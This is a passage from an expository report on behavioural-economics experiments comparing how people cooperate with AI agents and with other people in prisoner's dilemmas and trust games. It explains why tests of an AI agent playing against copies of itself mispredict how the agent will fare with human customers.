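Two of the main comparisons, chat with no chat and an AI partner with a human one, also compare students at two universities. The two treatments with GPT-5.2 and chat took place in Lancaster, and the other two in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this not to matter because the recruitment, instructions and software were the same, and they may be right. Human pairs also had 40 seconds to chat, while pairs with GPT-5.2 had 120 to allow for the model's response time.

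No human pairs played without chat, so the 45.3% cooperation rate has no human baseline. An earlier experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler does not provide a comparable one, although it used the same nominal payoffs and people without chat cooperated only 26.1% of the time. In that experiment, 10% of moves were misreported and the payoffs followed the report, so a player needed to be about 40% confident in the partner for cooperating to be worthwhile, rather than 27%. This should lower cooperation with any partner.

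### From 98% to 45%

Anwar and Georgalos had no treatment in which GPT-5.2 played itself, but we can estimate how often two copies would cooperate. Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98% to 100% of supergames, and tit-for-tat best describes its play, with an estimated share of 90.3%. Suppose two copies play tit-for-tat and each opens with cooperation 99% of the time. Both open with cooperation with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and then keep cooperating. If either copy opens with defection, the two never cooperate in the same round, so the rate of joint cooperation is about 98%.

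This assumes that neither copy slips later. If each copy slipped in 3% of rounds, the joint rate would drop to about 81%. The assumption looks reasonable for GPT-5.2, which defected first in 0.4% of the no-chat breakdowns, or about one supergame in 243.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play itself in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. The two copies cooperated in 98.2% of their choices when the prompt gave them a plainly worded persona, and in 23.0% when it gave them a more descriptive version of the same persona. A 98% cooperation rate is therefore realistic for this model, but only under some prompts.

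The same rewording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 percentage points across four scripted opponents, compared with 75.2 points when it played a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to the wording when they played themselves, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive. In self-play, both copies receive the new wording and then react to each other's changed behaviour, which can exaggerate a change in the agent. Testing only one kind of partner would have given Ye and colleagues a misleading idea of the wording's effect.

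Anwar and Georgalos estimate that, without chat, 40.2% of people always defect, 40.0% play grim trigger, 9.4% play tit-for-tat, 5.6% always cooperate and 4.8% play win-stay lose-shift. An agent that plays tit-for-tat never reaches joint cooperation with people who always defect. With everyone else, it reaches joint cooperation in every round if it opens cooperatively and neither player makes a mistake. Its rate of joint cooperation with people is therefore at most about 60%, which is 38 percentage points lower than when the same agent plays a copy of itself.

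The observed rate was 45.3%, which leaves about 15 points to explain. Some of the gap was present in the first round, when people cooperated in 57.7% of supergames. In later rounds they cooperated 46.2% of the time. People's estimated error rate, the share of choices that departed from the best-fitting strategy, was 16.5%, compared with 3.0% for GPT-5.2. With a 16.5% error rate, a person gets through five rounds without an error only 41% of the time. One error by a grim-trigger player is enough to end cooperation, because GPT-5.2 defects in response and the person then defects for good.

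Errors of that size could more than account for the gap. But the joint rate rose from 34.3% in the first three supergames to 52.2% in the last three, so some of the apparent errors were probably people changing their minds about how to play.

None of this would have helped the developer beforehand, because the 40.2% figure comes from observing people play with GPT-5.2. Games between copies of the model could not have produced it, however many were run.

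The treatment with chat before every round offers a test of the square-root formula. If two copies of the AI again reached 98%, combining that with the 69.0% for human pairs gives 82%, close to the observed 83.2%. The match looks like luck, because the formula assumes that players ignore each other, and people didn't. People paired with each other cooperated individually in 76.3% of rounds. If they had acted independently at that rate, both would have cooperated in only 58% of rounds, well below 69%.

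### What cooperative copies never reveal

When two copies of an agent always cooperate with each other, their games don't show how either would respond to a defection, which matters a great deal once a partner defects. This response is an example of off-path behaviour, which is what a player would do after events that did not occur in the games observed.

Suppose four developers each test an agent against a copy of itself for ten rounds. Each agent uses a different strategy from the opening section, and both players cooperate in every round of all four tests. Each agent then plays a person who defects in round three and cooperates in every other round, whatever the agent does. The table shows the number of rounds in which both players cooperate.

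| Agent's strategy | With its own copy | With the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 8 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 10 | 2 |

Win-stay lose-shift does as badly as grim trigger here because it switches to defection after the person's lapse, then keeps defecting because it earns 37 a round against a cooperator. A real customer would soon stop cooperating with either agent, which would make things worse. The developers could run ten thousand more rounds between copies without learning which of the four agents they had.

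If two copies of a model almost never defect, their games don't show how the model responds to defection. Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases in ten it kept defecting until the supergame ended. People punished in 32% to 72% of cases, depending on the treatment, and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4, an earlier model, also tended not to forgive even a single defection. An agent that keeps punishing for the rest of a relationship would be a serious problem for a shop.

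Whether GPT-5.2 punishes defection permanently is less certain. The length of a punishment depends partly on the partner, because a tit-for-tat player will also defect to the end against someone who always defects, and this looks like permanent punishment in the record. About 40% of the people in the no-chat treatment seem to have always defected. The strategy estimates fit tit-for-tat (90.3%) much better than grim trigger (7.5%), which never returns to cooperation after a defection. But most supergames were short, and a punishment still under way when the game stopped might have lasted much longer. Cases in which the person went back to cooperating and kept cooperating would settle the question.

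Experiments between two AI agents can also fail to show whether an agent carries out its threats. In the treatment with chat before every round, GPT-5.2 threatened to punish in most of its turns but often didn't follow through when the person defected. Two cooperative copies of the model could exchange the same threats without either having to carry one out.

AI-only experiments can partly address this by using partners built to defect. *Nicer Than Humans* paired older models with opponents that cooperated at random, at varying rates. The 13 scripts in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* include permanent defectors, players that punish with increasingly long runs of defection, and a version of tit-for-tat that leaves 10% of defections unpunished. Every model faces the same scripts, which makes the models easy to compare. A developer would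 learn more about the refund agent's forgiveness by running it against a scripted customer that lies once and then behaves honestly than from thousands of disputes between copies of the agent.

Testing an agent against scripts still doesn't measure how people behave. It can show what the agent does after a defection in round one, but not how many customers will defect in round one, or what those customers will do when the agent retaliates.

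### When the inference would hold

The AI-only cooperation rate would apply directly to people if they played with the agent as its copy does in every situation that came up. Nobody expects customers in general to do this. It might be nearly true when a game is so simple, or the incentives so strong, that almost everyone makes the same choice, for example under a contract that makes honesty the better option whatever the other side does.

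AI-to-AI results would also be a better guide to cooperation with people if people ignored whether their partner was human or AI. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that contributions in a group game were equivalent, within five tokens, whether one member was labeled "human" or "AI". But participants saw only anonymous group totals, unlike a customer in a dispute with an agent. Ignoring the label also isn't enough, because participants who unknowingly played S# had no label to react to and still fought with it.

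An agent's cooperation with its copies predicts its cooperation with a person only if it doesn't treat the copies as special. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without that information, all but GPT-4o almost always defected, as in *CoopEval*. Six of the nine switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity and still cooperated fully at 100%. In many of their written explanations, they reasoned that a similar partner would make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to mutual cooperation.

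That argument may be sound for two copies, but it gives the agent no reason to cooperate with a customer. The effect also varied by model. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Most AI-only experiments don't tell the agents that they are copies, though a capable model might guess.

A less demanding approach is to measure strategies instead of rates. If the developer knew how the agent responds to every history of play, and how customers respond to the agent, they could calculate the joint rate, as with the 60% ceiling. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) takes the first step by inferring how each model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It then varies the payoffs, the chance of another round and the framing. None of the five models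 adapted consistently across all the tasks, so a strategy inferred from one version of the game may not hold in another. The developer would also still have to study people to learn how customers respond to the agent.

c(AI, AI) is the rate the developer needs only when customers have their own agents handle their disputes, which may become common. Both players in the practice runs would then be AI agents, as in the real disputes, but the one playing the customer would still differ from a real customer's agent, which is unlikely to have instructions to protect the shop's money.

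## How people treat a partner they know is a machine

People often cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine. For example, a customer who learns that an AI agent will handle a refund dispute may decide to exaggerate the damage before the agent has written anything. Experimenters measure this kind of reaction by having people play the same game with a human partner and with a machine. The drop in cooperation with the machine, called the machine penalty, ranges from nothing to about 40 percentage points.

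People may expect a machine to defect and want to protect themselves, or they may expect it to cooperate but feel little guilt about exploiting it. They may also think nobody loses anything when a machine loses money, or put less effort into working out what it will do. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | What experiments should find if it is right |
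|---|---|
| Lower expectations | People predict less cooperation from a machine and take fewer risks that pay off only if it cooperates |
| Less guilt | People predict as much cooperation from a machine but exploit it more, and feel less guilty afterwards |
| No one harmed | The penalty shrinks when a person receives the machine's earnings |
| Less mind-reading | People are worse at matching a machine's choice, even when both players want the same thing |

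### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested the first two explanations against each other in nine experiments with 1,975 online participants. Each participant played a single game with either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and knew which. The AI cooperated about as often as people did in the same role.

The clearest result comes from a simplified trust game. The first mover can stop the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second mover. The second mover then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the partner gets nothing. The first mover has already cooperated, so the second mover can't be exploited. 75% of second movers chose the even split with a human partner, compared with 34% with an AI partner.

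Before the first move, second movers expected at least as much trust from the AI as from a person (83% predicted that the AI would trust them, and 79% that a person would). First movers, who had no opportunity to exploit anyone, trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78% and 74%).

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 100, R = 70, P = 30 and S = 0, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI. Most of this 13-point difference came from people who expected the AI to cooperate but defected anyway. In the published counts, 71% of those who expected a person to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 54% of those who expected the AI to cooperate. Among participants who expected defection, 17% cooperated with a person and 16% with the AI. Slightly more participants predicted cooperation from a person (59%) than from the AI (52%), a difference that could easily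 be chance. If people had expected cooperation from the AI as often as from a person, and had otherwise behaved as they did, cooperation with the AI would have risen only from 36% to about 38%.

Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test whether participants wanted to beat the machine rather than earn more. In this game, both players earn 100 points if they cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and the cooperator earns nothing, so the defector beats their partner but earns less than they would have by cooperating. The cooperation rate was 86% with a person and 80% with the AI, which was not a significant difference, so rivalry seems to be a minor factor at most. Mistrust of outsiders doesn't explain the results well either, since earlier research found that people cooperate less with members of other groups mainly because they expect less cooperation from them.

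A first mover in the trust game might trust for selfish reasons, and some second movers may have felt they owed such a partner nothing. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which the partner's cooperation could only be kind. The partner, player two, could stop and keep a safe amount or give player one the last decision, which could lose player two money but not gain them any. Player one then chose between $1 each and $2 for themselves. When given this choice, 43% shared with a person and 22% with the AI. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if they had taken it from the AI.

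These results support the guilt explanation, some more strongly than others. The trust game result is hard to explain by chance. The prisoner's dilemma result has a p-value of 0.028, but in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### From one round to several

The gap between how much people cooperate with a person and with a machine can grow over repeated exchanges, which a refund dispute usually involves. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a Spanish laboratory. In the one-shot games, people cooperated as readily with an artificial agent as with a person. In the repeated games, which had a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to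 defect while expecting it to cooperate. They did this even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human.

The missing penalty in one-shot games conflicts with the finding of Karpus and colleagues. This may be because a human received the Spanish agent's earnings, while the AI in the American prisoner's dilemma earned nothing for anyone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same human received the agent's earnings in the repeated games, where the penalty did appear.

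In an earlier paper by the same team, *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2021), between 60% and 80% of people cooperated with other people across the rounds of the repeated game, and between 20% and 40% cooperated with an AI. Expectations at the start of each task were again about equal. Participants also gave fewer emotional reasons for their decisions when they played the AI, which the paper attributes to a lack of empathy rather than fear.

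Not all of that 40-point gap is a reaction to the partner's identity. The team had trained the AI to mimic people's decisions in earlier games with each other, and people tend to answer defection with defection. If the AI learned to do the same, a few extra defections in the first round would have led both sides to defect more in later rounds. A shop would care about the total gap, but the first round is a better measure of the effect of identity than the average.

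### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

Lower expectations seem to matter more when the machine is a chatbot people have heard of. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 participants play five games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, a real participant who received the earnings. In four of the six treatments, the other player made two choices in each situation, one in case a person decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

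| Participant's choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most common option in a matching game | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

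Dvorak and colleagues found almost the reverse of the pattern in *Algorithm exploitation*. Trust fell by 12 points, although a first mover cannot exploit anyone. Cooperation in the stag hunt also fell, although a player who defects against a cooperator there earns less than by cooperating. Second movers, who could exploit their partner without risk, returned only slightly less. In a questionnaire, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. Dvorak and colleagues' preliminary explanation is a general lack of trust, but they say their experiment can't identify the exact mechanism.

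The two experiments introduced the machine differently, which may explain much of the disagreement between their results. Karpus and colleagues described an AI that its makers were developing to care about outcomes as people do. Dvorak and colleagues named ChatGPT and showed examples of its output on unrelated tasks. In their experiment, exploiting ChatGPT also took money from another participant, which may have restrained second movers. The term "AI partner" is vague, so people's expectations depend on what else the experimenter tells or shows them.

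In the two remaining treatments, players could secretly hand their decision to ChatGPT, and their partners made a single choice without knowing who had decided. Players handed over 41% of these decisions, and participants expected others to do so often. Yet this did not appear to make them treat their partners worse. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the choices into an index of how much they benefit the players, which was 0.69 towards a person, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. If participants had weighted their responses to a person and to ChatGPT by how often each was deciding, the index for an unknown partner would have been about 0.67.

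So people seem to give an unidentified partner the benefit of the doubt. A shop could avoid the penalty by leaving customers unsure, but it would be hiding something that many customers would want to know and that the law may require it to disclose. Karpus and colleagues also warn that people who are never sure whether a partner is human may start to exploit humans too.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

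In a game between two people, a player who defects against a cooperator takes money from the other person. This is not the case when the other player is a machine and nobody receives its earnings. The points on the screen still look like a prisoner's dilemma, but only the participant's points turn into money, so defecting maximises the amount that people take home. A participant may therefore defect simply because they understand the payoffs.

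von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, looked at how 160 earlier experiments had handled this. In 132 of them, participants learned nothing about what happened to the machine's money. Only nine experiments gave it to a person.

They then ran their own experiment with 1,198 American participants, of whom 899 made decisions. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of them better for the decision-maker. Some made these choices in a dictator game, in which the partner has no say. Others moved second in a game where the partner first decided whether to leave the choice to them. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the partner.

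| Partner and recipient of the partner's money | Choices that favoured the partner |
|---|---|
| Person | 29.9% |
| Machine, with the money going to another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine, with the money going to its programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine, no information about the money | 14.5% |
| Machine, which keeps the money | 13.4% |
| Machine, with nobody receiving the money | 9.4% |

The gap between how participants treated a person and a machine was about 15 points when they weren't told who received the machine's money, and still about 6 points when they were told a person did. On these figures, around 60% of the gap in the most common experimental design comes from participants who think, or choose to think, that they aren't taking money from anyone.

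von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people give to a partner's earnings. When a participant is ahead, the model values an outcome at

(1 − β) × own earnings + β × partner's earnings.

The estimated weight β was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine whose money went to a human, and between −0.01 and 0.05 for the other machines. Under this model, a second mover in the trust game of Karpus and colleagues values the even split at 70 and taking everything at 100(1 − β), and so prefers the even split when β is above 0.3. A second mover with the average β for each partner would therefore share with a person but not with a machine that earns no money for a human. Because β varies between people, a third of second movers still shared with the AI.

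Participants who were not told where the machine's money went also seem to have believed what suited them. When asked afterwards, 41.9% said that nobody received it. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play and had nothing to gain from either answer, and only 18.2% of them said the same. Customers may similarly tell themselves that a false claim costs the shop nothing.

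The shop loses money when its agent is too generous, but customers may care less about that than about a stranger's loss. In a later version of the trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and those participants still exploited it. A developer who hopes to reduce the penalty by telling customers who loses money should test the actual message, since "our shop" might have less effect than "another customer".

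### Reading a machine's mind

*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019) reviews several brain imaging experiments in which people played the same game with humans and with computers. Brain regions associated with inferring another person's beliefs and intentions were less active when the partner was a computer. Unfair offers in the ultimatum game produced less activity in a region linked to negative emotions when they came from a computer.

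But the computers in some of these experiments followed a simple, known rule, so there was little to infer. Lower activity also doesn't show that people cooperate less as a result. A matching game run by Dvorak and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Two players earned more if they independently picked the same one of five planets. Players couldn't exploit each other and had no reason to fear defection, yet fewer participants chose the most popular planet when their partner was ChatGPT. They may have found its choice hard to guess, or they may not have tried very hard.

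Some people clearly think about what a language model will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game called a beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If all three reason far enough ahead, they all choose zero. The students' average choice was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

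Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four said the models would cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone could share the prize. But both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which were already old by the time of the experiment) had chosen 50, and any lower number would have beaten them. Students always played against people first, so practice may explain some of the difference in average choices. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session where practice was most likely to have had an effect, the difference shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant.

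In a social dilemma, a customer who thinks the agent reasons like a game theorist may expect it to defect, and so defect first. A customer who thinks it is built to be helpful may expect it to cooperate, and then either cooperate in return or exploit it. Asking participants only how much cooperation they expect would miss some of these differences.

### When other people may be using AI

A machine can affect cooperation even when every player is human. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) recruited 241 participants in Germany for a one-shot public goods game with the same numbers as Fehr and Gächter's, including 20 tokens per player. They mainly compared two sets of participants who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that nobody else could use it either, while the other knew that some members of their group might.

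The first group contributed an average of 9.53 tokens and the second 7.39, which is 22% less. The paper reports 29% because it divides the difference by the lower figure. The difference is only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), so the true effect could be much smaller. Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

Participants expected others to contribute almost as much when AI use was possible (7.28 tokens) as when it was not (7.79). The amount they thought others would consider appropriate fell more, from 8.64 to 6.61. This suggests that the possibility of AI use weakened a social norm more than it lowered expectations. Most participants were still conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, but those in the group where AI use was possible responded less strongly to others' contributions.

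In a second game, the group's return depended on the member who made the least effort. With AI, average effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours out of 20, and participants did expect less effort from others. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help, because a good adviser would see that everyone gains from high effort.

When asked for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times. Someone who expects AI users to be selfish will therefore be right about only some of them.

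A less worrying result comes from Shen and colleagues (2025), who gave only some players AI assistance in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma and found no significant change in overall cooperation. Their players interacted in pairs rather than groups of four, so this result may not conflict with the earlier one. Still, it is too early to conclude that AI assistants make people less cooperative with each other.

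### Japan and the United States

The machine penalty varies across countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and prisoner's dilemma with 600 participants in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans in the original experiments.

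| | US, person | US, AI | Japan, person | Japan, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second movers who shared in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Players who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The penalty in the trust game was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan. There was no penalty in the prisoner's dilemma in Japan. The team had predicted exploitation in both countries, though perhaps less in Japan.

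Guilt followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was the AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 for the AI and about the same for a person. The American difference may be an underestimate, because most second movers exploited the AI but only a quarter exploited a person, and those who exploited a person were probably the least prone to guilt. However, participants reported their feelings after the game, and Karpus and colleagues caution that guilt may not cause the difference in behaviour.

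The abstract says that exploitation of machines "is absent in Japan", which is too strong. The experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a penalty of the size observed there, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that none exists. There is much better evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not significant among players who expected cooperation.

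An older experiment did find that people in Japan cooperated less with a machine than with a person, but only when the partner's face looked foreign. De Melo and Terada recruited 945 people in Japan and the United States for a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Everyone played against the same script, which defected first and then copied the participant's last move, but some believed that they were playing a person. The partner appeared as a virtual face that looked either Japanese or American. When the face looked foreign, people cooperated 41% of the time with a supposed person and 34% with a machine, with no significant difference between the countries. When the face looked local, neither country showed this penalty for machines. Both experiments suggest that what people associate with the machine matters, so a developer can't assume that Japanese customers will treat every agent like a person.

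The penalty can also disappear within a single country, as it did in Anwar and Georgalos's chat experiment and the group game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes agents designed to remove it by talking with people before they play.

### Why AI-only experiments leave the penalty out

Measuring the machine penalty requires knowing how often people cooperate with other people and how often they cooperate with partners they know are machines. An experiment with only AI players provides neither rate. Running more games, using a better model or adding more kinds of AI opponent doesn't help, because there are still no human players.

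The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Dvorak and colleagues shows the size of the resulting error in a simple case. ChatGPT always cooperated, so two copies would have had a joint cooperation rate of 100%. People cooperated with people 56% of the time, and since they chose without seeing each other's move, two of them would both have cooperated about 31% of the time. The square-root formula from the previous section combines these into a forecast of √(1 × 0.31), or 56%, for a person and ChatGPT. The actual joint rate would have been 49%, the rate at which people cooperated with ChatGPT. The forecast is too high by 7 percentage points, which is exactly the machine penalty, because the formula doesn't account for people treating partners differently.

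In that example, most of the fall from 100% to 49% occurs because people often defect against any partner, and the penalty accounts for only a small part. If the penalty were 41 points, as in the American trust game, the error would be far larger. The developer could not tell from the AI-only result which case applied.

Telling the agent that its partner is human may well change how it plays, since *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* found that information about the opponent altered GPT-4's play. But the experiment still wouldn't measure the penalty, which comes from how people react to the agent. Suppose the refund agent cooperates in 95% of disputes when its prompt mentions a human customer and in 99% when it doesn't. The developer has learned something useful about the agent but still doesn't know whether customers will lie to it more often than to a clerk.

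The developer could tell one copy to act as a customer who knows that the shop uses AI. The copy's choices would then predict how customers react, and the prediction might be right. But it would have to account for the customer's country, how the shop describes the agent, and who the customer thinks will pay. Only data from real customers could confirm that it did.

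## How people respond to what the agent does and says

Knowing that a partner is a machine can change how people play from the first move. During the game, they also react to what the machine does and says. They learn its habits, retaliate, exploit it or look for another partner, and the agent then responds to them. A customer who catches the refund agent in a false statement may be less honest in the next dispute, and the agent may then be suspicious of that customer's claims. Two copies of the agent also respond to each other, but both have the same habits.

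### The feedback loop

In each round of a repeated game, a person compares the agent's last move with what they expected, decides whether to trust, punish or exploit the agent, and makes a move. The agent's next move depends on its strategy and the person's move, so small differences in how either player responds can add up over many rounds.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, measured the human half of this loop. They had 60 biology students in Germany play 60 rounds against computer programs. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Suppose people react only to the last move, with these probabilities. If an agent cooperates in a share y of rounds, a person's long-run cooperation rate x is

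x = 0.22 + 0.59y.

The agent's strategy gives a second equation. Tit-for-tat copies the person's last move, so y = x, and x = 0.22/(1 − 0.59), or 54%. The table shows the results for four strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Agent cooperates | Person cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 81% |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections | 79% | 69% |
| Tit-for-tat | 54% | 54% |
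| Always defect | 0% | 22% |

The first three agents all cooperate in every round with their own copies. People defect 19% of the time even against the agent that always cooperates. Tit-for-tat responds to each of those defections by defecting, which makes the person much more likely to defect again. This cycle of retaliation lowers human cooperation by another 27 percentage points.

By this calculation, the agent that always cooperates gets the most cooperation from people. But the calculation assumes that people respond to every agent by the same rule, and several experiments suggest that they don't.

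### Punishing an unfair partner

Hilbe and colleagues designed their experiment to test a strategy that theory favoured. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does:

partner's payoff − l = s × (own payoff − l), with s between 0 and 1.

An extortionate strategy sets l to P, the payoff for mutual defection, and takes the larger share of any gain above it. A generous strategy sets l to R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and bears the larger share of any loss below it.

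The strongest extortion program in the experiment used s = 1/3. It cooperated 69% of the time after both players cooperated, 54% of the time after it defected and the partner cooperated, and never after the partner defected. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a partner who always cooperates with this program averages 1.91 points a round, while the program averages 3.73. That split is unfair, but the partner still gets more than the 1 point a round from mutual defection, so a partner who cared only about money would keep cooperating.

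Most of the students resisted extortion. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs and in 67.7% with generous ones. The extortioners earned more than their own partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues therefore treat resisting as a form of costly punishment.

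The students may have punished extortion without recognising it. Applying the 81% and 22% probabilities to the programs' rules predicts cooperation rates of about 37% with extortioners and 63% with generous programs, a difference that makes up most of the observed gap. The probabilities come from the same games, so this is a consistency check, not an independent test. Still, it suggests that people can punish a strategy by copying its last move, even when its unfairness becomes visible only over many rounds.

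The students also didn't know that they were playing a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students in China, varying whether students knew their opponent was a computer and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students knew and played 500 rounds (2.94 points a round against 2.26). Under those conditions, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate program (68%) as with the generous one (65%).

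Students who knew they were playing a computer were more likely to cooperate after it had defected than students who didn't know. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. If so, customers might tolerate an AI refund agent that takes slightly more than its share more readily than a human clerk who does the same. Customers are unlikely to have 500 disputes with one shop, but even over 60 rounds, generosity had no earnings advantage when students knew they were playing a computer.

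Punishment also does little if the other player doesn't respond to it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the extortioners were people who could earn a €10 bonus by competing successfully. Their partners often defected in reply, at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other. They succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium, and in other games cooperation broke down.

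AI agents vary widely in how they respond to the same treatment. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open-weight models played 30 rounds against Hilbe and colleagues' four programs. Students who played the same programs had cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous ones than with the extortionate ones. Among the three reasoning models, that gap was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a small DeepSeek model and 2 for Olmo. The two models without reasoning training cooperated an average of 3 points less with the generous programs. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

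A person who tried defecting against Llama would therefore find no bad consequences, while defecting against Qwen would probably end its cooperation. Qwen's gap grew from 53 to 80 points after a short reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. A shop would probably use a much larger model than these, so the figures may not carry over, but a developer could run the same test on the refund agent.

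### The most cooperative agent

The best evidence that people don't simply return an agent's cooperation comes from Wang, Song and colleagues' *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), the published version of the 2024 paper on imperfectly fair agents. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Participants knew they would have a new partner in every round, and each player sent two messages before choosing.

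Some participants played other people, and the rest played GPT-4 with one of three personas. The selfish persona maximised its own payoff, and the cooperative persona aimed to help its human partner. The fair persona balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own. None of the prompts included instructions to cooperate, defect, or keep or break a promise.

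People cooperated with fair agents about as often as they did with other people. Their cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and about a full standard deviation lower with selfish ones. But with only 144 participants in each group, cooperation with fair agents could also be lower than with people, by up to about a third of a standard deviation.

Talking was not enough to secure cooperation. Participants often agreed to cooperate with each of the three kinds of agent, but they often broke the agreement. They broke promises more often with cooperative agents, which consistently kept theirs, than with fair agents, which sometimes didn't. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, however, a conversation before play raised cooperation with GPT-5.2, whose tit-for-tat play gave its partners a reason to keep their word.

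In a repeated game with one partner, unconditional cooperation can backfire because the other player can earn more by defecting. With the payoffs from the opening section and an 80% chance of another round, a person paired with an agent that always cooperates can expect 185 points from always defecting and 150 from always cooperating. Against an agent that plays tit-for-tat, a person who always defects can expect only 105.

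This can't explain the result here, because participants never expected to meet the same partner again, and defecting paid more in every round, whichever persona they faced. Wang, Song and colleagues think social norms explain it. After the game, they paid participants for correctly guessing how often others in the same treatment had cooperated. Participants who had played fair agents gave the highest guesses, higher even than those who had played people. Guesses were split among those who had played cooperative agents, as if some thought it normal to return the agent's kindness and others thought it normal to take advantage of it.

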